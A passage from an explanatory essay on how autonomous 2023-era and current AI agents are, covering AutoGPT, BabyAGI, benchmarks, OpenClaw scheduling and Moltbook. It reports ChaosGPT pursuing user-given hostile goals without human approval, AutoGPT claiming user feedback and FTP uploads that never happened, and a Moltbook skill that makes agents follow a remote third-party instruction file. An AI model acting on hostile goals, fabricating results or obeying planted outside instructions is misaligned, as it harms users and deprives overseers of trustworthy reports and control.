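Only the command has any effect outside the conversation. In the example, the criticism identifies a real problem, but the command doesn't address it, and the scaffold doesn't check whether it does. The thoughts do go into the history, so the model may well save the prices at the next step. Dan Chen of the investment firm Sequoia read the code in 2023. Chen's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* describes a version of AutoGPT that could make a stronger check by calling the model a second time to review a proposed action and explain whether it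 was good or bad. But the reviewer is the same kind of model and may make the same mistake.

A reply can also be correctly formatted but make no sense. Chen set up an agent to plan a birthday party for a daughter who likes unicorns. The model replied with a sensible summary, then requested a nonexistent file called "daughter_preferences.txt".

AutoGPT's plan, unlike BabyAGI's task list, is only a few lines of text in the model's reply. The code never uses the plan to decide what happens next, so the model can drop or rewrite it at any step. When bicycle D turns out too expensive, the model can look for a replacement immediately, whereas in BabyAGI that task would have to wait in the queue. AutoGPT is an agent by Anthropic's definition because the model directs the process.

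The number of tools an agent has is better evidence of what it can affect than of how much it decides. *Decoding Auto-GPT*, a walk-through, suggests that AutoGPT is "as autonomous as the number of tools it possesses", and questions how autonomous an agent with only a search tool would be. Such an agent could not do much, but it could still choose every search and decide when it had found enough. A nightly backup script makes no decisions, even though it may have access to every file on a computer.

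### Message history, stored memory and files

AutoGPT's short-term memory is the history of messages in the current run. In AutoGPT's original code, the scaffold builds a prompt in a fixed order before each call. It starts with the instructions and goals, then adds the date and time, then some stored memories under the line "This reminds you of these events from your past". It fills the remaining space with the message history, working backwards from the newest message until it reaches the token limit, so the oldest messages drop out first.

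The user's goals are part of the instructions, so they stay in every prompt. If the user wrote the $1,500 limit into a goal, it will still be in the prompt at step 30. But the price of bicycle A, which the model read at step 3, may no longer be there.

Stored memory is meant to recover such details. AutoGPT converts the steps of a run into embeddings, as BabyAGI does with its results, and retrieves the entries that seem relevant. Unlike BabyAGI, it passes on the text of these entries, which is an improvement. But a similarity search may still miss the price of bicycle A when the model needs it, so the prompt also leaves part of the remembering to the model, with an instruction to "immediately save important information to files".

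By default, the program kept its memories in a file on the user's computer. *Auto-GPT*, the project's instructions from April 2023, also covers storing them in several databases, including Pinecone and Redis. In that version, the program wiped its memory whenever it started, unless the user had chosen Redis and changed a setting. A second bicycle run would therefore begin with no memory of the first. The model could still search for files left by an earlier run, and the user could load documents into memory, such as a folder of bicycle manuals.

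### Approving each step, or none of them

By default, AutoGPT stops after every reply and waits for the user. Typing "y" runs the proposed command, "y -10" runs the next ten commands without stopping, and "n" ends the program. The user can also type a comment, such as "only look at shops that deliver to Scotland", which AutoGPT adds to the message history. Typing a comment is the only way to reject one step without ending the run.

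In continuous mode, AutoGPT runs each command as soon as the model outputs it, without pausing. The user turns this mode on by starting the program with the option "--continuous". AutoGPT's developers described it as "100% automated" and did not recommend it, warning that the agent might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise. The user can stop the agent by pressing Ctrl+C.

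| Decision | Default setting | Continuous mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the goals are | User | User |
| Which command comes next | Model, unless the user comments | Model |
| Whether that command runs | User | Nobody: it runs automatically |
| What happens to a bad command | User can stop it beforehand | User can only stop the program, probably afterwards |
| When the work is finished | Model, or user by typing "n" | Model, or user by interrupting |

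The model, tools, prompt and memory can be the same in both modes, so the agent is no more capable in continuous mode. The prompt includes the constraint "No user assistance" even when a user is approving every step. If the model issues a command to delete the file that contains the bicycle prices, the mistake is the same in both modes, but in the default mode the user has a chance to notice it before the file is deleted.

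This setting also explains why the project's own descriptions of AutoGPT seem inconsistent. On GitHub, it was described as "an experimental open-source attempt to make GPT-4 fully autonomous", which fits continuous mode. The later documentation calls it "semi-autonomous" because the user has to authorise every action, which is true in the default mode.

The difference between the modes can be smaller in practice than in the table. A run of 50 steps requires 50 approvals, or five if the user types "y -10" each time. A user who types "y" 50 times without reading anything supervises the run no more than one who leaves it unattended in continuous mode. Reading a command is also not always enough to judge it. A command to run a Python file includes the file's name, but the user would have to open the file to find out what the code does.

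### What 50 steps cost

AutoGPT itself was free, but users paid OpenAI for every call to the model. In 2023 the version of GPT-4 with a context window of about 8,000 tokens cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. Suppose that each step sends 6,000 tokens and receives 1,000:

```
input:     6,000 tokens × $0.03 per 1,000  =  $0.18
output:    1,000 tokens × $0.06 per 1,000  =  $0.06
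one step:  $0.18 + $0.06                   =  $0.24
50 steps:  50 × $0.24                      =  $12.00
```

Three quarters of the $12 pays for input, because at every step the scaffold sends the goals, the 19 commands and as much history as will fit, and the user pays for all of it again. A plain chatbot could answer the bicycle request in one call, for less than the price of one step.

*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) gives a similar, well-known estimate. It assumes that every step fills the whole context window, with 6,400 tokens of input and 1,600 of output, which comes to about $0.29 per step, or $14.40 for 50 steps. The exact figure matters less than the number of steps, which nobody knows in advance. Analytics India Magazine quotes a disappointed user who had "wasted $10 of API access", enough for about 42 steps at $0.24 each.

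The prompt of 18 April includes the sentence "Every command has a cost, so be smart and efficient", but no price, budget or running total, so the model had no information about how much it had spent. The developers advised users to set a spending limit in their OpenAI accounts. This was good advice for continuous mode, because an agent that never finished would cost $28.80 an hour at two steps a minute, or about $230 over an eight-hour night.

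### ChaosGPT

In early April 2023, a user ran a modified copy of AutoGPT, which they named ChaosGPT, in continuous mode. According to The Decoder, its role was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The user gave it five goals: to wipe out humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, manipulate people and become immortal.

ChaosGPT searched the web for information about nuclear weapons and tried to recruit other AI agents to help. It also posted on Twitter, and Vice quoted one tweet that ended by saying humans must be eliminated before they do more harm to the planet. None of this brought it noticeably closer to any of its goals.

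The "nefarious plans" that Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* attributes to the bot were the user's. The user wrote the role and the goals, and chose the mode in which nobody would approve the steps. The user probably also supplied the link to Twitter, since the standard command list of 18 April has no command for posting there. The model contributed the steps, which were the ones the standard commands would suggest for almost any goal. An agent given the bicycle request would also search the web, and might start a helper.

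ChaosGPT is therefore poor evidence that language models develop hostile goals by themselves. It is better evidence that this model would work towards a hostile goal supplied by a user, at least by looking things up and writing threats. It also shows how little a person had to do to remove human approval from such a run. The results were weak partly because of the model's limited capability. A more capable model with the same goals and the same setting would be more dangerous but no more autonomous.

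### From agent to workflow builder

A company formed around AutoGPT in 2023 and hired most of the people who maintained the code, according to AI Engineer. In October it announced that it had raised $12 million from investors including the venture capital firm Redpoint.

The company's next product was a different kind of system, on which people build agents by connecting blocks. Each block represents an action, such as sending an email, calling a language model or checking a condition. Richards (2024), who announced the product in *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform*, defined an agent as "essentially an automated workflow that you design" and added that it need not use AI at all. Most such agents would be workflows as Anthropic's engineering guide defines the term.

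The model chose every command in the 2023 program, but on the platform, the person who connects the blocks decides what happens and in what order. A model produces only the output of its own block. Someone could rebuild the bicycle workflow there with one block to search the shops, another to extract the prices and a third to write the page.

Richards said that the platform's constraints would make its results reliable and predictable, a reasonable goal after 2023. He also advertised "continuous agents", which keep running and start work when something triggers them, such as a new email. In the original program, "continuous" had meant that nobody approved the steps. The new agents could be more automated than the old one but much less autonomous.

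The original program is still available as AutoGPT Classic, but the company no longer supports it. The company describes it as an experiment that "has concluded its initial research phase" and recommends the codebase for educational purposes only.

In 2026 the company began to give some of the decisions back to models. AutoGPT's *What's New* (2026) lists repeated upgrades to a feature called AutoPilot, and an AI chat inside the workflow builder. AutoGPT's home page now advertises a team of AI "Experts" for jobs such as sales and research, under a general assistant called Otto. The user describes a job in plain English, and Otto passes it to a suitable Expert and reports back. The page says "No workflow canvas required", but people who want to define the steps themselves can still use the visual builder.

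The user also now chooses which accounts each Expert can use and sets a threshold above which it needs approval to spend money, instead of typing "y" or "n" as in 2023. The page's illustration shows a threshold of $20, with $6 already used. This is close to the promise in the original agent's documentation to give the agent more autonomy and "only require consent for select actions".

It is harder to tell how much an Expert decides, because Experts can choose how to respond to a request but can also run workflows that somebody built in advance. If Otto passed the bicycle request to a research Expert, the model might choose each search, as BikeGPT did, or it might start an existing workflow and wait for the result. Either way, the user would receive a page about five bicycles and would need the record of the run to find out which had happened.

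## How the 2023 agents performed, and why

AutoGPT and BabyAGI left many decisions to the model, and in 2023 the model often made bad ones. When researchers tested AutoGPT on questions with known answers, it did barely better than the same model without tools. Current agents are far more capable, but they run in the same kind of loop, so the early failures are a good introduction to what can go wrong.

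### AutoGPT on GAIA

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that people find simple but tedious. One of the easier ones is how many patients a certain clinical trial on acne enrolled, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The annotator took eight steps in a web browser and eight minutes to find the answer, 90. Every question has one short answer, so a program can mark the responses. Level 1 questions usually take no more than five steps, Level 2 questions roughly five to ten, and Level 3 questions can take any number.

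| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 0.24 |
| AutoGPT, running on GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with plugins that a person chose | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

AutoGPT did better than GPT-4 alone at Level 1, according to the figures from Mialon and colleagues, although their text calls its performance there disappointing by comparison. It fell behind at Level 2, where it answered one of 245 questions correctly. Over all three levels, AutoGPT answered 22 questions correctly and GPT-4 alone about 20. Adding the tools and the loop therefore produced about two more correct answers, and AutoGPT took forty times as long over the easy questions. Careless set-up is an unlikely explanation, because one of the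 paper's authors worked at AutoGPT, but Mialon and colleagues do suggest that AutoGPT's prompt and settings may have held GPT-4 back.

The plugins in the fourth row were tools that users could add to ChatGPT at the time. A person guessed which plugins each question would need, whereas AutoGPT had to choose its own tools. GPT-4 with plugins answered about 68 questions, three times as many as AutoGPT. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who chose the tools, because the plugins were different from AutoGPT's commands. But GPT-4 with plugins was clearly more capable, even though it made fewer of its own decisions.

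### A simulated shop and a simulated house

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested four language models in the same AutoGPT-style scaffold on two kinds of task. WebShop is a simulated online shop with about 1.2 million products from Amazon. The agent receives a request, such as one for a folding faux-leather storage box of a certain size, and succeeds only if it buys the right product with the right options at the right price. ALFWorld is a text game about household jobs, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. The paper compared these agents with small models that other researchers had trained on examples of each task.

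| Who or what chose the actions | WebShop (50 requests) | ALFWorld (134 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: buy the first search result | 6% | not tested |
| Small model trained for the task | 22.7% | 30.6% |
| AutoGPT-style agent with Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGPT-style agent with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT-style agent with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT-style agent with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |

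Vicuna, an open model, scored zero on WebShop because it could not format its replies as the scaffold required. GPT-4's lead over the trained model on WebShop was less than one request in 50, which is too small to be meaningful. Its lead on ALFWorld was large, even though Yang and colleagues allowed it fewer steps than the trained model.

The agents also differed in how readily they spent money. GPT-3.5 bought something in 43 of the 50 WebShop runs, but only 6 of those purchases were right. GPT-4 bought something in 34 runs and was right in 12. Buying the wrong item and buying nothing both count as failures in the success rate, though a real shopper would usually prefer an agent that buys nothing.

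### The first reviewers

Avram Piltch tried both programs for Tom's Hardware in April 2023 and could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". His most successful AutoGPT run took 45 minutes and dozens of steps to produce a three-page website for an invented web design company. The home page described a team of experienced developers that Piltch had never mentioned. The privacy policy said that the company might collect names and addresses, although one of the goals he had set was a policy saying that it collected no user data.

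Piltch thought a person hired for the job would have asked questions. AutoGPT had no command for doing that, so it filled the gaps with generic text. Piltch concluded that such agents might be too autonomous to be useful.

In *On AutoGPT*, also from April 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, looked for results from other users. He first wrote that AutoGPT had accomplished "nothing, absolutely nothing", then admitted that this was not quite fair. Some people had found it useful for market research, but the other good reports were about things that GPT-4 or Bing could essentially do already. He also noticed how few people were showing off finished work. That is weak evidence, since satisfied users may not post, but it agrees with the benchmarks.

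Mowshowitz's forecasts have held up rather well. He expected the most successful agents to be "less universal, less auto, and more bounded" for a while, a description that fits the workflow platform AutoGPT's company built the following year. He also expected the next generation of models to perform much better.

### Four failures and how to find them in a log

Both agents could get stuck repeating themselves. Piltch asked BabyAGI for five how-to articles about Windows 11. It wrote the first article on its list, then replaced the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. BabyAGI's design makes this likely, because the prompt that asks the model for new tasks leaves out most of the finished ones. AutoGPT also got stuck in loops, and Xiao mentions users whose agents were still stuck after running all night. He blames the small set of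 commands and the model's weakness at breaking a problem into parts. Another likely cause is that a failed command barely changes the next prompt, so the model gives nearly the same reply. Chen describes agents that tried to open a tweet, received an "unauthorized" error and did not consider logging in.

Loops are easy to detect, since a few lines of code can check for the same command three times in a row. But the agent still needs something better to do next, so loops are not as easy to fix as Mowshowitz thought.

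**Drifting from the goal.** The privacy policy is an example. AutoGPT keeps the user's goals in every prompt, so the main model still had the instruction. But it planned to have a helper agent write the pages, and the helper would receive only what the main model passed on, so the instruction may have been lost at that step. An agent can also pursue the wrong goal from the start, and the log of such a run can look orderly. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) report that their own agent tried to raise an error score that it should have lowered, because the task description did not specify that lower was better.

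AutoGPT sometimes invented a result and then built on it. While writing a Windows tutorial, it proposed testing the text on a group of users, and Piltch approved the step. About ten seconds later, it reported that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received", though there had been no users and the text had barely changed. During the website run, it planned to upload the files to a server for which it had no password. The upload never happened, but its next thoughts referred to "our successes with FTP(S) transfer". AutoGPT adds these thoughts to its message history, so later steps treat the invented events as real.

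When Huang and colleagues ran their agent on Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, and had it improve a program that classifies small pictures, about 20% of runs failed because the model's output contained unsupported claims of knowledge or results. In one run, the output described an accuracy of 26.35% as an improvement, although the line above gave the original accuracy as 51.80%. In another 40% of runs, the agent got stuck correcting errors in its own code. With GPT-4, the agent avoided most of these problems but more often failed because of a bad plan, usually one made in the first few steps.

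Piltch asked BabyAGI for five Windows topics, but it kept finding new ones until he interrupted it. He had made stopping one of AutoGPT's goals to be sure that its run would end.

A reader can find all four in a log without knowing much about the model:

| Failure | What to look for | On the bicycle request |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating finished work | The same command with nearly the same input, and nothing learned in between | A third search for the price of bicycle A, which is already in a file |
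| Drifting from the goal | A run of steps that serve none of the user's goals | Ten steps comparing helmets |
| Building on an invented fact | A claim that no earlier tool result supports | "The shop confirmed the price by phone", from an agent with no telephone tool |
| Never stopping | New commands after every goal is met | A fifth rewrite of the finished recommendation |

Invented facts take the most work to find. An agent can fluently explain a step it never took, so the reader has to trace each important claim back to the tool result it came from.

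### How small errors compound

Long runs are fragile even when each step is fairly reliable. Suppose that a run has n steps, that all of them must succeed, and that each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before. Two steps then succeed with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and the whole run with:

```
P(run succeeds) = p^n

0.95^50  = 0.077    about  8%
0.99^50  = 0.605    about 60%
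0.999^50 = 0.951    about 95%
```

An agent that gets 19 steps out of 20 right sounds good, yet it would fail more than nine runs in ten at the 50 steps that Xiao considers normal for a small task. The length of the run matters as much as the error rate:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

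Cutting the error rate to a fifth, from 5% to 1%, allows a run five times as long with the same chance of success.

Agents can also repair errors. If an agent notices and corrects a fraction r of its errors before they do damage, a step comes out right either because it succeeded at once or because it failed and the agent repaired it:

```
p' = p + (1 - p) × r
   = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80
   = 0.99
```

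Catching 80% of the errors therefore raises the success rate of a 50-step run from 8% to 60%, even if the model makes as many errors as before. So a test the agent can run, or a tool that returns a clear error message, can help as much as a better model.

The assumption of independent steps is false in several ways, some of which improve the result. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with every step succeeding, and half are hard, with each step succeeding at a rate of 0.90. The average is still 0.95, but the agent now completes about half of its 50-step runs instead of 8%, because it finishes all the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones. Some errors are also harmless, like a useless search that costs a few cents. But steps may become less reliable as a long history fills the context window and early details drop out.

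An agent's chance of repairing an error also depends on the kind of error. A model that checks its own work is likely to overlook the kind of mistake it tends to make, and a bad plan can make every later step look correct. In the study by Huang and colleagues, agents that began with a bad plan had difficulty recovering. A catch rate of 80% is realistic for code that crashes, but probably not for cases where the agent has misunderstood the task.

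Errors compounding over a long run explain only part of AutoGPT's results, because it also often failed at single steps. With a success rate of 0.95 per step, it would have answered 60% of ten-step questions. It answered only 0.4% of the questions at Level 2 of GAIA, which corresponds to a success rate of about 0.58 per step even if every question took ten steps.

### Better models or better scaffolds?

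Agents have improved a great deal since 2023, and both their models and their scaffolds have changed. Separating the two effects requires changing either the model or the scaffold while keeping the other fixed.

In the ALFWorld test, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the same scaffold raised the success rate from 7.5% to 48.5%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares both models and scaffolds on 165 of the GAIA questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% in one scaffold and 49.7% in another, a difference of one question. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Opus 4 in the second scaffold raised the score to 64.8%. The choice of scaffold did affect the cost of the GPT-4.1 runs, which was $110 in one and $74 in the other.

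These figures suggest that the model accounts for most of the improvement, at least on short research questions. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gives a similar account. It bet from the start on agents that run for hours, but according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the models were not good enough during its first year. This is a customer's testimony on its supplier's website, so it deserves less weight than the measurements.

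A scaffold can still keep a model from doing what it is capable of. Huang and colleagues ran Claude-1 in AutoGPT, in a LangChain agent and in their own scaffold, with 25 runs of up to 50 actions each. Their scaffold, which had the advantage of being built for this kind of work, had a much better success rate on five of the tasks. On most of the others, all three were close to zero. But adding a searchable log of past steps to the scaffold made results worse on the easier tasks, perhaps because the log distracted the model.

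Yang and colleagues found something similar when they added suggestions from the small trained models to each prompt. In WebShop, five suggestions per step raised GPT-4's success rate from 24% to 32%. In ALFWorld, one suggestion per step raised GPT-4's rate from 48.5% to 51.5% but lowered GPT-3.5's from 7.5% to 3%. Such suggestions seem to help only if the model can tell when to ignore them.

In the conference version of the research-agent study, *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), the best agent used the newer Claude 3 Opus and succeeded in 37.5% of runs on average. Its success rate ranged from 100% on a well-known older dataset to 0% on recent competitions. The model's training data may have included material about the older datasets, so a high score on familiar tasks is a poor guide to performance on new ones.

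### A proof that took 11 days

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days and wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof for human readers in 1995. The agents had to rewrite such a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and supply everything that mathematicians take for granted. Their proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Lean's main library of mathematics.

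The first attempts failed in a familiar way. Anthropic reports that the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the researchers switched to another scaffold, Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind it, describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could look up what was already proved, find a statement by its description in plain English, and choose what to prove next. The tree preserved finished work and showed every agent what remained, which BabyAGI's task list did badly.

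This is the best evidence that scaffolds still matter. Two reasonable scaffolds may score the same on a ten-step question, but an agent's context window cannot hold the state of 11 days of work. This evidence does not show that Prove2Me would have made the 2023 models succeed, some of which could not reliably fill in a reply form.

The compounding formula shows how much checking contributed. The final proof depends on 29,511 theorems. If each had a 0.999 chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be less than one in a trillion. Lean rejects invalid proofs, so an agent that writes one has to try again, and the repair rate for these errors is close to 100%.

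Lean does not check whether a statement is useful, however, and an agent can waste days trying to prove something false. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's reasoning, and the second checked this, agreed and dropped its planned approach. AutoGPT's "criticism" field was also meant to catch mistakes, but nothing forced the agent to act on what it wrote there.

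People made few of the decisions during the run. They wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other Lean, and occasionally set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a certain part soon. But they had also chosen the goal and built the tree. Although the agents repaired thousands of small errors, the researchers fixed the largest one by changing the scaffold when the early attempts collapsed.

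The agents also had a known proof to follow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, called the result extraordinary, but The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also said we learn nothing about mathematics from it. The result demonstrates the ability to carry out an enormous, well-specified job.

The size of a job doesn't show how closely people direct the agents that do it. According to Scientific American, the full proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, takes up about 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. If agents rewrote that proof in Lean while people directed every stage, the result could be a greater achievement than the Fermat proof but involve less autonomy.

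### Why autonomy and capability need separate judgements

Autonomy concerns who made the decisions, while capability concerns how well the task turned out, and the two can change independently. In ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were equally autonomous because they had the same tools and the same freedom to choose each action, but GPT-4 succeeded more than six times as often. On GAIA, GPT-4 had less autonomy when a person helped choose its tools, but it performed better.

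An agent that keeps failing and needs a person to rescue it can still be autonomous, because its bad decisions take effect if no one is watching. A wrong purchase in WebShop, for example, would have cost real money in a real shop. The failures did make the agents less useful. Chen wrote in 2023 that agents still needed a good deal of human direction to be effective, and nobody could hand AutoGPT a job and rely on the result.

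Autonomy and performance are connected in practice, because people give more freedom to systems that work. Few users would leave the AutoGPT of 2023 alone with a credit card for 11 days, but a company might do so with a current agent. A fixed workflow can also produce good results, so good results alone don't show that a system is autonomous.

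## Judging self-direction

An evaluator can judge an agent's self-direction by asking whether a person, ordinary code or the model made each of five decisions: when to start work, what goal to pursue, how to divide it into subtasks, which step to take next and when the work is finished. The answers often differ within one system, as they did for BabyAGI, so it is better to record them separately than to give one verdict on the whole agent.

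The model makes a decision if its output determines what happens next and the code would also have accepted a different output. The plans in AutoGPT's replies were not decisions in this sense, because the code never used them. If a scaffold asks the model to name the next tool but offers only one, the model's reply looks like a choice in the log, even though the programmer had already chosen the tool.

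### Where to find the five decisions

| Decision | Where to look | The model decides if |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work | The first entry in the log; any scheduler settings | It arranged the run itself, without a request to do so |
| Who sets the goal | The user's message, standing instructions and checklist files | It took up an aim that nobody gave it and the task did not require |
| Who divides the goal into subtasks | The code and the prompts, then the steps in the log | Neither the code nor the prompts list the subtasks |
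| Who picks the next step | The code that runs after each reply from the model | The code runs whichever permitted action the reply names |
| Who decides the work is finished | The conditions that end the loop; the last entry in the log | The model ended the run, rather than a limit, an error or a person |

An agent's code alone can mislead a reader about who divided a task into subtasks, because a person may have put a plan in the prompt. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with four models and eight variations of the plan. In runs with a plan in the prompt, a person had divided up the work, although the model still chose each command. Without one, the models fell back on routines from their training, which were often incomplete or inconsistently applied. Such a routine counts as the model's own division of the task,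 since nobody chose those steps for that particular problem, but it is weak evidence that the model worked out a plan to suit the problem. A poor plan in the prompt led to worse results than no plan.

The last entry in a log also needs careful reading, because either the model or a limit set by the programmer can end a run. Franklin and Graesser wrote that a software agent typically "runs until it decides not to". If the bicycle agent stops after comparing four bicycles instead of five, the model has wrongly decided that the work is finished. If the agent is still comparing the fifth when it reaches its limit of 50 turns, the limit has ended the run and the model has made no such decision. The user gets an incomplete page in either case.

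The comparison below covers six systems. "AutoGPT" means the 2023 program, and the coding agent is a typical current one that edits files and runs tests.

| System | Starts the work | Sets the goal | Divides it into subtasks | Picks the next step | Decides it is finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | User | User | User, message by message | User | User |
| Fixed workflow | User or timer | User, within what the programmer allowed for | Programmer | Programmer | Programmer |
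| BabyAGI | User | User | Model | Model, by ordering the list; code fixes the sequence of calls | Nobody, so the user interrupts |
| AutoGPT | User | User | Model | Model; the user can refuse by default | Model or user |
| Coding agent | Usually the user | User | Model, unless a person supplies a plan | Model, within its permissions | Model, up to a limit |
| OpenClaw | User, timer or outside event | User, or whoever wrote an installed checklist | Model, within any checklist | Model, within its permissions | Model for one run; a repeating schedule continues |

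AutoGPT and the coding agent have almost the same entries. The coding agent is far more capable, but the table does not measure capability.

### How OpenClaw starts work without a new message

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs continuously on the user's own computer, and people mostly communicate with it through messaging apps. It can message its user hours after the user last wrote, which makes it seem to act on its own initiative.

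OpenClaw's *Automation* describes several ways for a run to start. The user can schedule a job for a certain time or at regular intervals, such as a report at nine every morning. An incoming email or a request from another program can also start a run. "Standing orders" give the agent permanent authority to do some kind of work. The software adds them to every session, but they need a schedule for the work to happen at set times. A "heartbeat" gives the model a turn every 30 minutes by default, so it can report anything that needs attention.

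Between these runs, a scheduler made of ordinary code keeps time and calls the model when a job is due. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, the scheduler runs inside the Gateway, the part of the software that manages connections and tools, and "not inside the model".

In the version that OpenClaw documented in July 2026, each heartbeat sent the model a fixed message with instructions to read a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md, if there was one, and "follow it strictly". The model was also instructed not to infer old tasks from earlier chats, and to reply "HEARTBEAT_OK" if nothing needed attention. The software normally discarded that reply, so the user saw nothing.

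The software sent this fixed message in the user's name but hid it from the history in its own chat windows, so a user would see an alert with no request before it. Someone who reads the underlying transcript may think the user typed the request. To find out who started a run, an evaluator has to compare the transcript with the scheduler's records.

Suppose the user adds "check whether bicycle C is back in stock" to the checklist. At two o'clock the scheduler starts a turn, and the model opens the shop's page, finds the bicycle in stock and messages the user. The user decided that the agent should check, the scheduler set the time, and the model chose how to check and whether to report the result.

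### Is a timer initiative?

When a model acts on a timer that a person has set, the person made the decision in advance, so the model has not shown initiative. In Nous Research's Hermes agent, for example, the user types one instruction, such as to check a deployment every ten minutes, and the software sends it again each time "as a normal user turn" (*Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*). The user could get the same effect by typing the instruction again every ten minutes.

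The question of how to judge a program's self-direction is older than language models. IBM once defined agents as programs that act for a user "with some degree of independence or autonomy". Franklin and Graesser asked whether this definition would cover a payroll program, and then asked, "What if it called itself on a certain day of the month?" Such a program would be more automated than one a clerk has to start, but it would make no more decisions about the payroll.

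Some of OpenClaw's settings let the model decide more for itself. In the July version, the software skipped the heartbeat if the checklist file was empty, but if the file was missing, the heartbeat still ran and the model decided what to do. A user who deleted the file to keep the agent quiet would therefore have given it more freedom than one who emptied it.

The user could also let the model rewrite the checklist when it went out of date. If the model then read about a brake fault and added a daily check for recalls of bicycle A, the timer would still start each run, but the model would have chosen what the later runs were for. It would then be fair to say that the model showed some initiative.

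OpenClaw came closest to initiative with an experiment called inferred commitments, which the *Automation* page still listed in May 2026. The software picked out follow-ups from conversations and raised them at a later heartbeat. If a user had mentioned choosing a bicycle after a trip, for example, it might have brought the subject up the following week without being asked. The developers removed the feature in version 2026.8.1, and users now have to create each reminder explicitly.

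OpenClaw agents have shown less initiative in practice than these options allow. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that they rarely used schedules and heartbeats to act independently, and readily asked their operators for detailed instructions. One did so even though its operator had told it to act autonomously. A bug disabled scheduling for some agents in the first few days, but the researchers saw no unprompted use after they fixed it. Most of the seemingly autonomous actions involved a person who restarted a job, noticed a failure or triggered a heartbeat by hand.

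### Moltbook and the regularity test

Sometimes a third party writes the checklist. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and OpenClaw users could install it as a "skill", a file of instructions for the agent. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), the skill instructed the agent to add a line to its heartbeat checklist. From then on, the agent fetched a second file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and followed it step by step, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The model chose the words of each post while following a routine that Moltbook's operators had written.

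Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting. The method measures how regular the gaps between an account's posts are:

```
CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap
```

A low coefficient of variation (CoV) means that the account posts at regular intervals. Li counted accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced. A 44-hour shutdown gave this reading some support. Owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards, and the irregular accounts came back first, as one would expect if people were attending to them.

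But regular posting is evidence of a timer, and a timer says little about who decides. A script that posts the same advertisement every four hours has a CoV of zero, so it would count as perfectly autonomous. Now take an agent that checks Moltbook every four hours and posts only when it finds something worth answering. It posts after each of the first four checks, finds nothing at the next nine, and then posts again:

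```
gaps between posts:   4, 4, 4 and 40 hours
average gap:          52 / 4 = 13 hours
standard deviation:   15.6 hours
CoV:                  15.6 / 13 = 1.2
```

Li's method would class this agent as human-influenced, although nobody intervened and its model made more decisions than the script. There is also some doubt about the timer, since *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding by Eziz that Moltbook's four-hour heartbeat did not appear reliably in posting times. The 15.3% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of agents that directed themselves.

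### Does an assigned goal rule out autonomy?

In most of these systems a person sets the goal, and some writers think this means the systems are not autonomous. Jaeger (2023), in *Why artificial "agents" are not (and won't be) proper agents*, argues that living things can set intrinsic goals because they manufacture themselves, and that algorithms cannot set such goals. On this view the bicycle agent is not autonomous, because it would not have researched bicycles unless someone had asked it to.

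Franklin and Graesser's definition supports the other side of the dispute, despite its phrase "its own agenda", because they allow somebody else to design that agenda. By "autonomous" they mean that an agent "exercises control over its own actions", which the bicycle agent does while it runs.

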